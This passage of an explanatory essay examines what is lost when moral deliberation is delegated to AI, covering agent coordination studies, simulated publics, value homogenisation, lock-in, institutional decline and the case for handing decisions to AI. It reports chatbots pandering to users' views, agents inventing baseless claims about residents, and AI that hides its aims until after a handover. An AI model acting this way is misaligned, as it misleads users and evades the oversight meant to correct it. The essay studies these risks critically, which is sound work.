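In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as for only a side dish, and the shared agent met it about twice as often as the teams did. The teams did worse for different reasons in different tasks. With the computing budget, fewer agents did anything as teams grew, apparently because none took responsibility for setting priorities. With the group orders, other agents' messages often arrived too late. The request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but was in the text that agent was working from in only 47% to 67%. More than half of the Claude teams' runs also included at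 least one baseless claim about a person, according to a language model whose assessments nobody checked against human judgement.

The clinic is closest to the town's problem, since giving an urgent patient a slot meant moving someone else's appointment. Opus 5's agents did better there when they could not message each other, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Clear instructions helped more. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team succeeded in 95% of cases and beat the shared agent.

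These failures are therefore avoidable, but the remedy depended on someone knowing what the agents should aim for. Paliskara and colleagues could score the results because they had decided in advance which jobs mattered most and which patients were urgent. In the town, residents are arguing about what matters most. One shared agent would coordinate better once they had agreed on priorities. Before then, someone would have to give it priorities, and the council would be close to handing over the decision.

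Habermolt avoids some of these problems because its agents submit rankings to a fixed voting rule instead of bargaining or making bookings, so no agent can overrule another or act before reading the rest. An invented claim would still do harm. If a resident's agent told the others that her father had savings, no one in the deliberation would know this was false, and she might never see the claim.

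### Simulated publics

A council could also ask a model to play the people being represented instead of consulting them. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system in which several language-model agents discuss a policy, each playing a stakeholder with particular demographic characteristics. The system does not force the agents to agree, and it reports who the policy would affect, the reasons behind each position and where the positions still differ.

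Simulating participants before a meeting could be helpful. A simulated night-shift carer might object that the town visits only in the mornings, and officials could fix the problem or put it on the agenda. But the objection is a guess about what carers think, and no carer has chosen the agent or can correct it. Low and Duys raise the same difficulty about all systems that model individuals or whole populations to predict their behaviour, such as those built by Artificial Societies, Simile and Aaru. They add that predicting how people would vote does little to create legitimacy.

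The loss would be greatest if the council treated the simulation as a consultation. No one would have heard the seventy households, and the residents would have gained neither practice nor information. Even a simulated public that was accurate on average might miss what a real one would have contributed, such as an applicant's two falls last winter.

### Robots at the gym

In a talk transcribed on SayIt, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says that delegating deliberation is "exactly like sending our robots to the gym to lift weights for us". The robots may lift a lot, but Tang asks what the point would be.

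Tang described the Habermas Machine as interviewing people and building digital twins that deliberate in simulation, but that description fits Habermolt better. The Habermas Machine does predict how people would rank its drafts, but participants write their own opinions, criticise the result and vote on it. They therefore do some of the deliberation themselves, though not the hardest parts.

The comparison is sound as far as practice goes, because an agent that argues about waiting time gives its user no practice at arguing, however well it argues. Low and Duys accept this, and say that sending an agent risks letting people's civic skills "quietly decay". No one has yet measured such a decline among users of these systems, and most users presumably still argue with other people elsewhere.

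But people lift weights in a gym only for the effect on themselves, while a town deliberates partly because it has to decide which forty households will get care. Using a crane on a building site makes sense because the beams need to go up. The gym comparison therefore covers *b* but leaves out the value of the decision. Someone who thinks the agents would choose better, or would choose equally well and save 960 hours, has not misunderstood what deliberation is for.

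The argument that delegation deprives people of practice in moral deliberation also assumes that they would otherwise have taken part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and exclude many working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. A housebound applicant who sends an agent to a meeting she could not have attended gives up no practice. If the agent interviews her about the care scheme first, she may even get a little practice she would otherwise have missed. For her, the opportunity cost is close to zero, provided that the agent expresses her view and not its model's usual opinion.

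However, she has other ways to be heard besides using an agent. She can complete a round with the Habermas Machine from home in about 15 minutes, and more than a thousand people in Camden answered a question about care. Enríquez and colleagues favour tools of this kind, which make it easier to take part but leave the judgement to people. The case for an agent is strongest where even 15 minutes is too much to ask, or where dozens of small decisions affect someone who would never hear about them.

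Low and Duys say they want to reach people who have been left out, not to replace those who already attend. But a council could not easily limit agents to the first group. Some of the eighty residents who now come to meetings would probably send agents too, and would lose the practice in deliberating that they get there. A council that can report three hundred agents taking part may also see less reason to pay for childcare, an interpreter or a minibus.

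## How individual reliance adds up across a society

A resident who asks a chatbot about the care scheme instead of attending the meetings saves six evenings, and the meetings go on almost as well without her. But if all her neighbours make the same sensible choice, there are no meetings, and everyone can end up worse off. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose attending takes each of the eighty residents 12 hours and gives them something they value as much as 5 hours of free time. Suppose also that each person's presence is worth 0.2 hours to every other resident, because people bring facts and objections that others hadn't thought of. If everyone attends, each resident gets 5 hours from attending and 15.8 from the other 79, a net gain of 8.8 hours after subtracting the 12 spent. If only one resident stays at home, she still gets the 15.8 hours of benefit from the others' discussion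 without spending any time. But if all eighty stay at home, each gains 0 hours instead of 8.8.

Economists call this a collective action problem. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses game theory to argue that delegating to AI can create such problems and that a society can get stuck in them. Once most people delegate, any one of them would lose a lot by stopping, even if they all get less from delegating than they did at first. For example, a resident who wanted to revive the meetings would have no one to deliberate with.

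Widespread reliance might also make moral views more uniform, reward selfish people at the expense of cooperative ones, or weaken the institutions that settle disputes. The evidence for these effects varies widely.

### Similar advice from every chatbot

People who all consult one chatbot share its mistakes and lose the disagreements that could alert them to those mistakes. If two neighbours consult separate advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other, the advisers disagree in 18% of cases, which gives the neighbours a reason to look again. Neighbours who consult a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer never disagree, and may take their agreement as confirmation. Research summarised in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) calls this reliance on a single system "algorithmic monoculture".

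Chatbots draw on a narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and compared 51,776 judgements by other users with those of ten language models. It sorted the values in both groups' reasons into 60 kinds. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both groups, so the models mostly repeated popular values and left out rarer ones.

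The models' verdicts were close to people's when people agreed with one another. When people were evenly split, the share of approving verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. The models tended to settle on one verdict, usually approval. People probably have the most reason to ask for advice when opinion is evenly split.

A second opinion from another company's chatbot may not add much. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared human annotators with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short moral cases. In one set of cases, people and models that judged an action wrong also chose the principles it violated from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and promise-keeping. On average, two models shared 69% of the principles that either chose, while two people shared 42%. Across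 all the cases, the models agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts and the people on 88%, so the models differed from people mainly in how similar their reasons were. The exact figures mean little because the study had only five annotators and a fixed list of principles. But variety in reasons is useful even when everyone agrees, because people who support a rule for different reasons will notice different cases in which it fails.

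*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models give more weight than people do to care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Larger models differed more from people, although models from different companies also differed from one another. Someone who argues that the town owes something to its lifelong residents is appealing partly to loyalty, and chatbots may give that argument less weight than the neighbours would.

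Running several copies of one model does not solve this problem. Copies that discussed moral dilemmas in groups approved more readily of breaking moral norms for the greater good than the same model did alone, according to *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025). Designers can reduce the narrowness, however. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values sampled from people's own reasons, the models' verdicts came 64.3% closer to the human distribution, though the diversity of values rose by only 13.1%. Such sampling would give a town's residents more varied advice, but two of them could then get different answers to the same question by chance, which neither would want from an adviser.

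### Whether people's own views converge

Narrow advice makes views more uniform only if people adopt it. Their views can shift without their noticing. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) describes research in which an AI's writing suggestions influenced people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks made up of people, language models, or both. Opinions in the mixed network seemed to converge faster, and the negative ones disappeared, while the human network ended with the most varied opinions. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the difference could be due to chance.

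The evidence is better for creative work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that an AI agent improved each person's work and saved effort, but the work as a whole became less varied as more people used the same agent. More varied agents and closer interaction with them helped preserve variety. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that shared models could standardise reasoning in general. Moral views may be harder to standardise than stories, since people already have convictions.

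Chatbots also tend to adapt to those convictions, which would push people's views further apart. In *AI Pandering*, researchers had language models play users who held different political views but didn't state their ideology. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots, which moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study did something similar when they knew the user's politics. Pandering and uniformity can occur together, because a chatbot could support whichever ranking each resident already prefers and still defend all the rankings with the same few values, much as Habermolt's agents wrote similar opinions for different people.

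AI may also show people considerations they would have missed. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people what a company should do about a product defect it had not fully disclosed. Those who had to consult an AI considered an average of 2.3 kinds of perspective, such as legal or technical ones, while those who could not use AI considered 0.9. The groups reached similar conclusions and did not differ significantly in how many kinds of counterargument they considered. Choi recruited each group separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

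Even if AI broadens each person's thinking, it could still narrow the group's. Ten residents who each think of a different consideration bring ten to a meeting. If a chatbot gives them all the same three, each resident has more to consider, but the group has only three. Choi's experiment measured the breadth of individual thinking, so it cannot show whether the group's thinking narrows.

Some research suggests that mixing people with AI preserves variety in groups too. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes research on joint creation in which groups of people and AI systems stayed diverse longer than groups of AI systems alone, apparently because people kept adding new ideas. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model influenced like-minded groups more than groups with mixed views, perhaps because even a neutral model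 gave them an outside view. A resident whose friends all have relatives on the waiting list might therefore hear a wider range of views from a chatbot than from those friends.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists conditions that will determine whether behaviour becomes more uniform, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' outputs are, how far the models personalise their answers and how closely people follow those answers. For moral questions, the similarity of outputs is the best documented of these conditions. Nobody has yet shown that AI has made a population's moral views more alike.

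### Feedback between users and AI systems

AI systems learn from people and also influence them. If this feedback is strong enough, it could lead to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later reflection can no longer change it.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how chatbots might reinforce their users' opinions. A resident tells a chatbot that people who have waited longest should get priority, and its developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. When the new version also favours those people, she takes this as independent support, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She becomes more confident, and the developer trains the following version on conversations that express this greater confidence.

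In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's reported belief a weight of λ<sub>1</sub>, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ<sub>2</sub>, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The users fail to reach the truth, however much evidence they gather, if:

(*N* − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

With 100 users, the condition is met if both weights are slightly above 0.1. If the AI gives each user the same weight however many there are, the condition looks almost impossible to avoid with a million users. If it instead divides a total weight of 1 among them, the condition becomes λ<sub>2</sub> > 1, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. The users in their model also never talk to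 one another, and they are estimating something with a true value, which moral questions may not have.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them, and their own views ended up close to one extreme on all four topics. This result may reflect how language models respond to an authority more than how people do.

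Their real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. The messages also show only what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed, and the topics may have narrowed because people were learning what each new version was good for.

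Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a different mechanism, in which personal assistants hold people to their own past values. Each assistant in their model forms a picture of its user's values and pulls the user towards that picture, which is always slightly out of date. If social conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the distance by which a user's values lag behind them is:

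lag = (*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

Here *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. In the standard settings, α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would be only 20% longer than without it.

Institutions can then slow down too, because they respond to what people currently value. In the model, if institutions adapt to public opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, a society without assistants changes half as fast as the underlying conditions, and one with standard assistants changes a third as fast. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

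In the model, the best values to have are those that best fit current conditions. This assumption is doubtful because a person who adapts slowly to a cruel government may be behaving well, and the researchers accept that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity. When conditions change steadily, users' values keep changing too but stay further behind, which falls short of lock-in. The risk is greater after a sudden shock, when the strong influence of an outdated assistant can keep people from catching up for a very long time.

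These models suggest opposite remedies. Less personalised chatbots would weaken the influence of people's past values but would expose everyone to the same views. More personalised chatbots would do the reverse. Talking to other people could help in both cases, because a neighbour's opinions are neither learned from one's own past conversations nor copied from everyone else. Human societies can also entrench bad values without AI, which some people consider a reason to delegate moral deliberation to it.

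### When committing to cooperate rewards the selfish

Reliance on AI could also change which kinds of people make up a society. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, show how this might happen even if the AI behaves perfectly. Their argument is purely theoretical, and there is no data on it yet.

Suppose carers in the town pair up at random to cover one another's shifts, and each can either keep the agreement (cooperate) or fail to turn up (defect). With the payoffs from the paper's example, each person's material gain is:

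| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these gains, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which makes it worth 6 to them instead of 3. They cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Nobody can tell the types apart. If 40% of carers are conditional cooperators, the chance that the other person will cooperate is at most 40%, so everybody defects and gets 1.

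Suppose people act through AI agents and can see which agent the other person uses. An ordinary agent lets its user cooperate or defect, while a "moral" agent can only cooperate. Conditional cooperators who meet a moral agent know they can safely cooperate with its user. Selfish people never adopt a moral agent, because it would stop them from defecting.

At a share of 40%, the model predicts that 70% of conditional cooperators adopt the moral agent, which is 28% of all carers. A selfish person gains 5 from meeting one of these adopters, which happens 28% of the time, and gains 1 otherwise, averaging 2.12. A carer with a moral agent gains 3 from each conditional cooperator and nothing from anyone else, averaging 1.2. Conditional cooperators who keep the ordinary agent average 1.56. Carers accept the moral agent's lower material return because it brings them mutual cooperation more often.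 When they include the extra value they place on mutual cooperation, both agents are worth 2.4 to them.

The society is better off at first, since everyone would have got 1 without the moral agent. But selfish people gain most. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material gains become more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. Applying their formulas to lower shares gives:

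| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral agent | Their average gain | Selfish people's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decline stops at one in six, when nobody uses the moral agent any more and everybody defects again. If the agent had never existed, nobody would have cooperated either, but 40% of the population would still have been willing to.

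Small imperfections change where the decline stops. If people can see the other person's agent only 80% of the time, they benefit less from committing themselves, and the decline stops at about 21%. If the moral agent lets its user defect, say, 10% of the time, it stays attractive for longer and the share falls to about 15.5%, so it does more damage than a perfectly reliable agent would.

Allowing people to refuse an interaction can prevent the decline. In one outcome, everyone uses the moral agent and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Even selfish people then adopt it, because nobody will deal with them otherwise, and everyone gets 3. But the right to refuse does not guarantee this, because other outcomes are also stable, and conditional cooperators never earn more than selfish people in any of them. If refusing is worth 0.5 to each side, selfish people can have an advantage even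 when conditional cooperators are only a tenth of the population. Without the right to refuse, nobody would have used the moral agent at that level. The result depends on which convention a community settles on, and people might reach a good one by discussing it.

The model's weakest assumption is that material success decides which values spread. People also learn values from parents, religions and arguments, and many admire generous people who do not get rich. The model also assumes that carers meet at random and only once, whereas real neighbours meet repeatedly and remember who let them down. Ao and Wu say that the mechanism applies to any visible commitment that binds one side and leaves the other free, so it isn't specific to AI.

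The model does bear on deliberation in one respect. Without AI, conditional cooperators fail to cooperate only because they cannot recognise one another. Six evenings of discussion would give them some chance to do so, but a moral agent makes this unnecessary. If people stop meeting because they have such agents, they may lose a way of finding trustworthy partners that would have outlasted the agents.

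### What institutions need to settle disputes

Legislatures, courts, ethics committees and public consultations all need people who can judge hard cases, records of the reasons for past decisions, ways to appeal, and habits of compromise. Delegating moral deliberation to AI could weaken each of these, though AI can also strengthen some.

In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota describes how an official can lose the ability to judge. An algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Eventually the official rarely overrides it, partly because the institution discourages doing so and partly because the official "has forgotten how". Sorota's example is the Dutch government's use of automated systems to monitor welfare benefits, which led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. That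 case predates chatbots, and although it shows that officials failed to correct a system, it doesn't show that they had lost the skill to do so.

In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern and a law clerk had used chatbots to help prepare the rulings. A ruling is supposed to record the judge's reasons so that the losing side can challenge it and later courts can follow it, but a fluent draft can supply reasons that nobody weighed. Lawyers in these cases noticed the mistakes because they had an interest in reading closely. A hospital ethics committee that met in private and adopted a chatbot's summary would have no opposing side to check it.

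A family that loses out in an AI system's ranking needs more than a clear explanation, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", as Sorota puts it. To appeal, the family needs an official who can defend the ranking or has the authority to change it, and who has enough experience to see when it is wrong.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and review its laws. Much drafting is routine, but legislators also reach compromises by arguing over wording, such as what counts as "need". *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critique of proposals to treat government as an information system, argues that people form their preferences as they govern, and that the officials who carry out a policy also shape it. A system that turns existing preferences into law would leave out both processes.

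The British government reported in May 2025 that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish public consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, which officials then checked. This saves weeks of tedious work, but officials read fewer of the responses closely and so may be less likely to notice one that fits no theme.

AI can also open an institution's discussions to more people, giving them more reasons to discuss without making the decision for them. Sorota reports that AI recorded and analysed the small-group discussions of a civic assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon. With the members' consent, organisers could share highlights with people who would otherwise have seen only the recommendations. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform uses machine learning to show where thousands of comments agree and disagree. People then work out a policy themselves.

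### How far institutions could decline

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the rule of law, universities and the free press depend on people who build up expertise, take responsibility for decisions and work with one another. In their view, AI systems undermine these institutions by eroding expertise, cutting decision-making short and isolating people. They think better answers would not prevent these effects, which follow from how the systems work.

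The argument that AI destroys institutions identifies real pressures, but the evidence does not support a claim that strong. Some uses of AI, such as those in Oregon and Taiwan, bring people into institutions. Institutions can also make rules about AI, as courts do when they require lawyers to check their citations. Many institutions were also in poor condition before AI, and some, such as a benefits office that never answered its phone, had little cooperation or accountability for AI to destroy.

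Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, makes a more limited claim. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have set its goals, but has no authority to choose those goals. Institutions that use it would still need five capacities. In the town, these would be:

- End-setting. Residents can question whether the scheme should aim to prevent hospital admissions or to relieve exhausted families.
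- Reason-giving. Someone can say why frailty counts for more than waiting time, in terms that a family could understand and dispute.
- Contestability. A family can challenge the ranking and has a real chance of changing it.
- Refusal and revision. The council can stop using the system and run the scheme in another way.
- Participation. People still have occasions to practise judging together.

Yao calls the erosion of these capacities "capacity dissolution". Unlike the loss of individual skill, it concerns whether anyone can still answer for the work. A council might have an excellent analyst and a formal appeals procedure, yet nobody who could explain to a family why a rule was written as it was. At first the change may look like an improvement, with faster decisions and clearer letters. The loss becomes apparent only when somebody needs to challenge or repair the system, and by then the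 council may have reorganised its work around that system.

One objection is that nobody can understand every system they depend on. Yao replies that not everyone has to, provided that an affected person can reach someone who understands the decision and can change it. Another objection is that the argument could justify keeping bad old routines. Yao accepts this danger and would remove any difficulty that gives people no useful practice, such as needless paperwork. A third is that AI can itself build these capacities. Yao answers that it does so only when it helps people exercise judgement rather than giving them a result that makes judgement unnecessary.

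These replies make the account reasonable but hard to test. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of whether institutions are losing these capacities. Yao suggests that institutions state in advance which capacity a new system might weaken, how people will keep exercising it, and what would trigger a review. For example, the council could decide to review its system if officials became unable to explain its rankings to an appeals panel. The council would also need to test the officials before introducing the system, since they may have been unable to explain the old points formula either.

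*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they need people's work, attention and cooperation. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants cannot ignore them for long. As AI systems take over these roles, people would lose this leverage, even if no AI tried to seize power. The losses could reinforce one another, because a state that drew its taxes mainly from AI companies would have more reason to protect those companies than to listen to its citizens. Eventually people might be unable to regain their influence.

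One objection is that people's influence also rests on laws, votes and property, which they would keep even if nobody needed their labour. Norway has drawn much of its income from oil for decades and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and several other oil-rich states have never become democratic. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of economic leverage, but leverage may matter in building them. Another objection is that people with capable AI advisers could see the danger coming and organise against it. That requires advice they may not want to hear. Tomašev and colleagues think that flattering assistants could make people less able to notice when they need to intervene, and that across a population this might lead to the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

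The town council has had to persuade residents to accept its care scheme partly because it relies on them. Volunteers fill gaps in the rota, relatives provide most of the care, and anyone who feels cheated can make the next meeting unpleasant. An AI system that ranks applicants does not by itself change any of this. Residents would lose much more leverage if machines also provided the care and the council stopped holding meetings.

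## The case for delegating, and what it depends on

Refusing to delegate has an opportunity cost too. If an AI system's ranking is better than the residents' own and the town chooses to deliberate instead, some frail people will end up in hospital who would have stayed out under the system's ranking. Some people expect this opportunity cost to become far larger than that of delegating.

### Virtue, competence and speed

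The case for delegating moral deliberation to AI predates chatbots. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a "superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He reasoned that such a system could easily surpass people at ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. Extra intelligence helps less if ethics is partly a matter of feeling, or of choosing what to live by.

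Supporters today often use the example of driving. They argue that once accident records show autonomous cars are safer, people should drive much less, and that once an AI system prevents disasters better than anyone can, withholding control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributes this reasoning to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others at the company. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will".

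The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives a much fuller version of this argument in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post for the newsletter of the research group Forethought. He proposes that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These systems would weigh moral arguments and change their values when they met a good enough one. They would not be today's chatbots or systems that preserve today's moral opinions.

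One reason to delegate is that AI systems might be more virtuous than people. Evolution shaped people to reproduce and left them with limited compassion and honesty, whereas developers can aim for those traits directly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models are already kinder and more reflective than people, and would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But seeming kind and reflective is weak evidence of virtue. A chatbot that takes the user's side in half of the quarrels where other people blamed the user is friendly but not fair. It also risks nothing by its answers, while a councillor who tells an angry family the truth may lose a seat.

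The argument from competence is easier to accept, because it does not require machines to have better values. Many important decisions depend on facts that are hard to work out, such as whether a new technology would let a small group threaten everyone else. In the town, a system that could predict which exhausted relatives were about to stop providing care would improve the ranking under almost any view of fairness.

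The remaining reason to delegate is speed. If technology changes very fast, people will face more decisions than they have time to discuss, and some threats may require a faster response than any human could give. But people can often settle the moral question beforehand, as hospitals do when they write rules for treating disaster casualties, and the system can then apply their rule quickly. This fails only for emergencies that nobody foresaw, and most questions like the town's can wait a few weeks.

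The argument from speed also takes the pace of AI development as given. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman co-signed in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that companies have a workable way to stay in charge of such systems. Every alternative to handover that Mowshowitz has seen looks either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all.

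### The size of the possible mistake

Bentham's Bulldog puts most weight on the danger of moral error. The essay quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that any past society was free of all three of systematic discrimination, unnecessary war and torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first without a comparable fault. One possible fault is our neglect of the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered. Another is the future neglect of digital minds. If computer programs can have experiences, such minds could eventually vastly outnumber people, and people have often neglected those who differ from them.

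Better advice might not be enough to prevent such errors. People already correct the mistakes they don't much mind correcting, so the ones that remain tend to be those they most want to keep. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. If an AI adviser recommended great sacrifices for wild animals, probably few people would make them, which is why Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to make decisions as well as give advice.

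The essay's rough guess is that a future people steer without any clear moral aim would have less than a tenth of the value of one that follows a good compromise between reasonable moral theories. The compromise would in turn have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. If the best future scores 100, continued human control without a clear moral aim scores less than 1. On these numbers, even a handover to AI with a 2% chance of reaching the best future is worth attempting, provided that failure scores no lower than 0.

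But a failed handover could be worse than nothing, as one of the essay's examples shows. "Totalists" measure a population's value by its total welfare, so they may prefer an enormous number of barely happy lives to a smaller number of very happy ones. "Critical-level" theorists think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so they could regard the totalist's ideal world as worse than nothing. Suppose a failed handover scores −100. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least slightly above 50%. Large stakes make it important to get the decision right, whoever makes it, but they favour handover only if the AI is likely enough to be right.

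People have also corrected moral errors. Abolitionists, many of them former slaves or religious dissenters, persuaded people that slavery was wrong when most respectable people accepted it. A language model trained on the books and newspapers of 1750 would have learned mainly from people who saw nothing wrong with slavery. Nobody knows whether such a model would have reasoned its way to abolition, but Bentham's Bulldog's argument depends on future systems being capable of that kind of reasoning.

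### Six conditions

The essay does not recommend handing anything over yet. Before AI systems take most critical decisions, they should satisfy six conditions:

- Alignment. There is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. They might behave well in important situations where they could misbehave, or researchers might be able to read their motives from their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude. They care about finding moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and can change their minds. Philosophers could judge whether they reason better than the best humans.
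- No lock-in. They remain willing to revise their values as they learn more.
- Coherence. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence. They are clever enough for the decisions in question, and overwhelmingly cleverer than people before they take most of them.
- Testing. They have done well at less important work, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

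Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current models fail on coherence, which is consistent with the finding that their verdicts on the same conflict vary with how the story is told. The conditions also depend on one another. A system should keep its values stable but give them up for a good reason, so it needs the philosophical aptitude to tell a good reason from a clever bad one. Of the six conditions, that aptitude may be the hardest to test.

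Alignment is hard to test. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent. A system that misbehaved only after the handover would pass every earlier test of its behaviour. Success at running a company would not settle the question either, because a company's accounts show whether it made money, and moral decisions have no comparable measure.

### Checking a proof and checking a moral conclusion

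People can sometimes rely on an AI's answer without trusting the AI at all. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long. No one could have read it, but within a day experts had certified it as correct. They could do so because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. As the Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed four things:

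1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement.
2. The code runs without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs agreed, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

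According to Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker accepted the entire proof in about 28 minutes. Only the first part, deciding whether the formal statement had the right meaning, needed human judgement.

Suppose an AI system concludes that frailty should always count for more than waiting time. A computer could check that a ranking of the 110 households follows from this rule, but not whether the rule is right, because the residents have no agreed statement of what fairness requires and no agreed premises from which to prove it. Nearly all of the moral case consists of the kind of work that needed human judgement in the mathematical one. The comparison with self-driving cars also fails here, because anyone can count crashes, while the residents have no agreed measure of fairness.

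In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable", but gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for optimism is that people know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution gave people this ability without selecting for it, so developers who train AI systems specifically to reason well might do better.

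One of the two approaches the essay considers is to improve AIs over successive generations. It is easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it, so human philosophers could train AIs somewhat better than themselves, those AIs could assess the next generation, and so on. The weakness is that people could check only the first generation. If each generation had a 90% chance of assessing the next one soundly, ten successive assessments would all be sound only 35% of the time. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast discussion with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse also doubted that such a process would work well enough. The summary adds that assessors might mark down moral conclusions that sounded strange to them and so entrench mediocre ones.

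The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to the one that did best. These tests would reveal bad habits of reasoning in general. But two systems could forecast equally well and still start from different views about whether waiting a long time gives someone a claim, and their forecasts would not show which system to believe.

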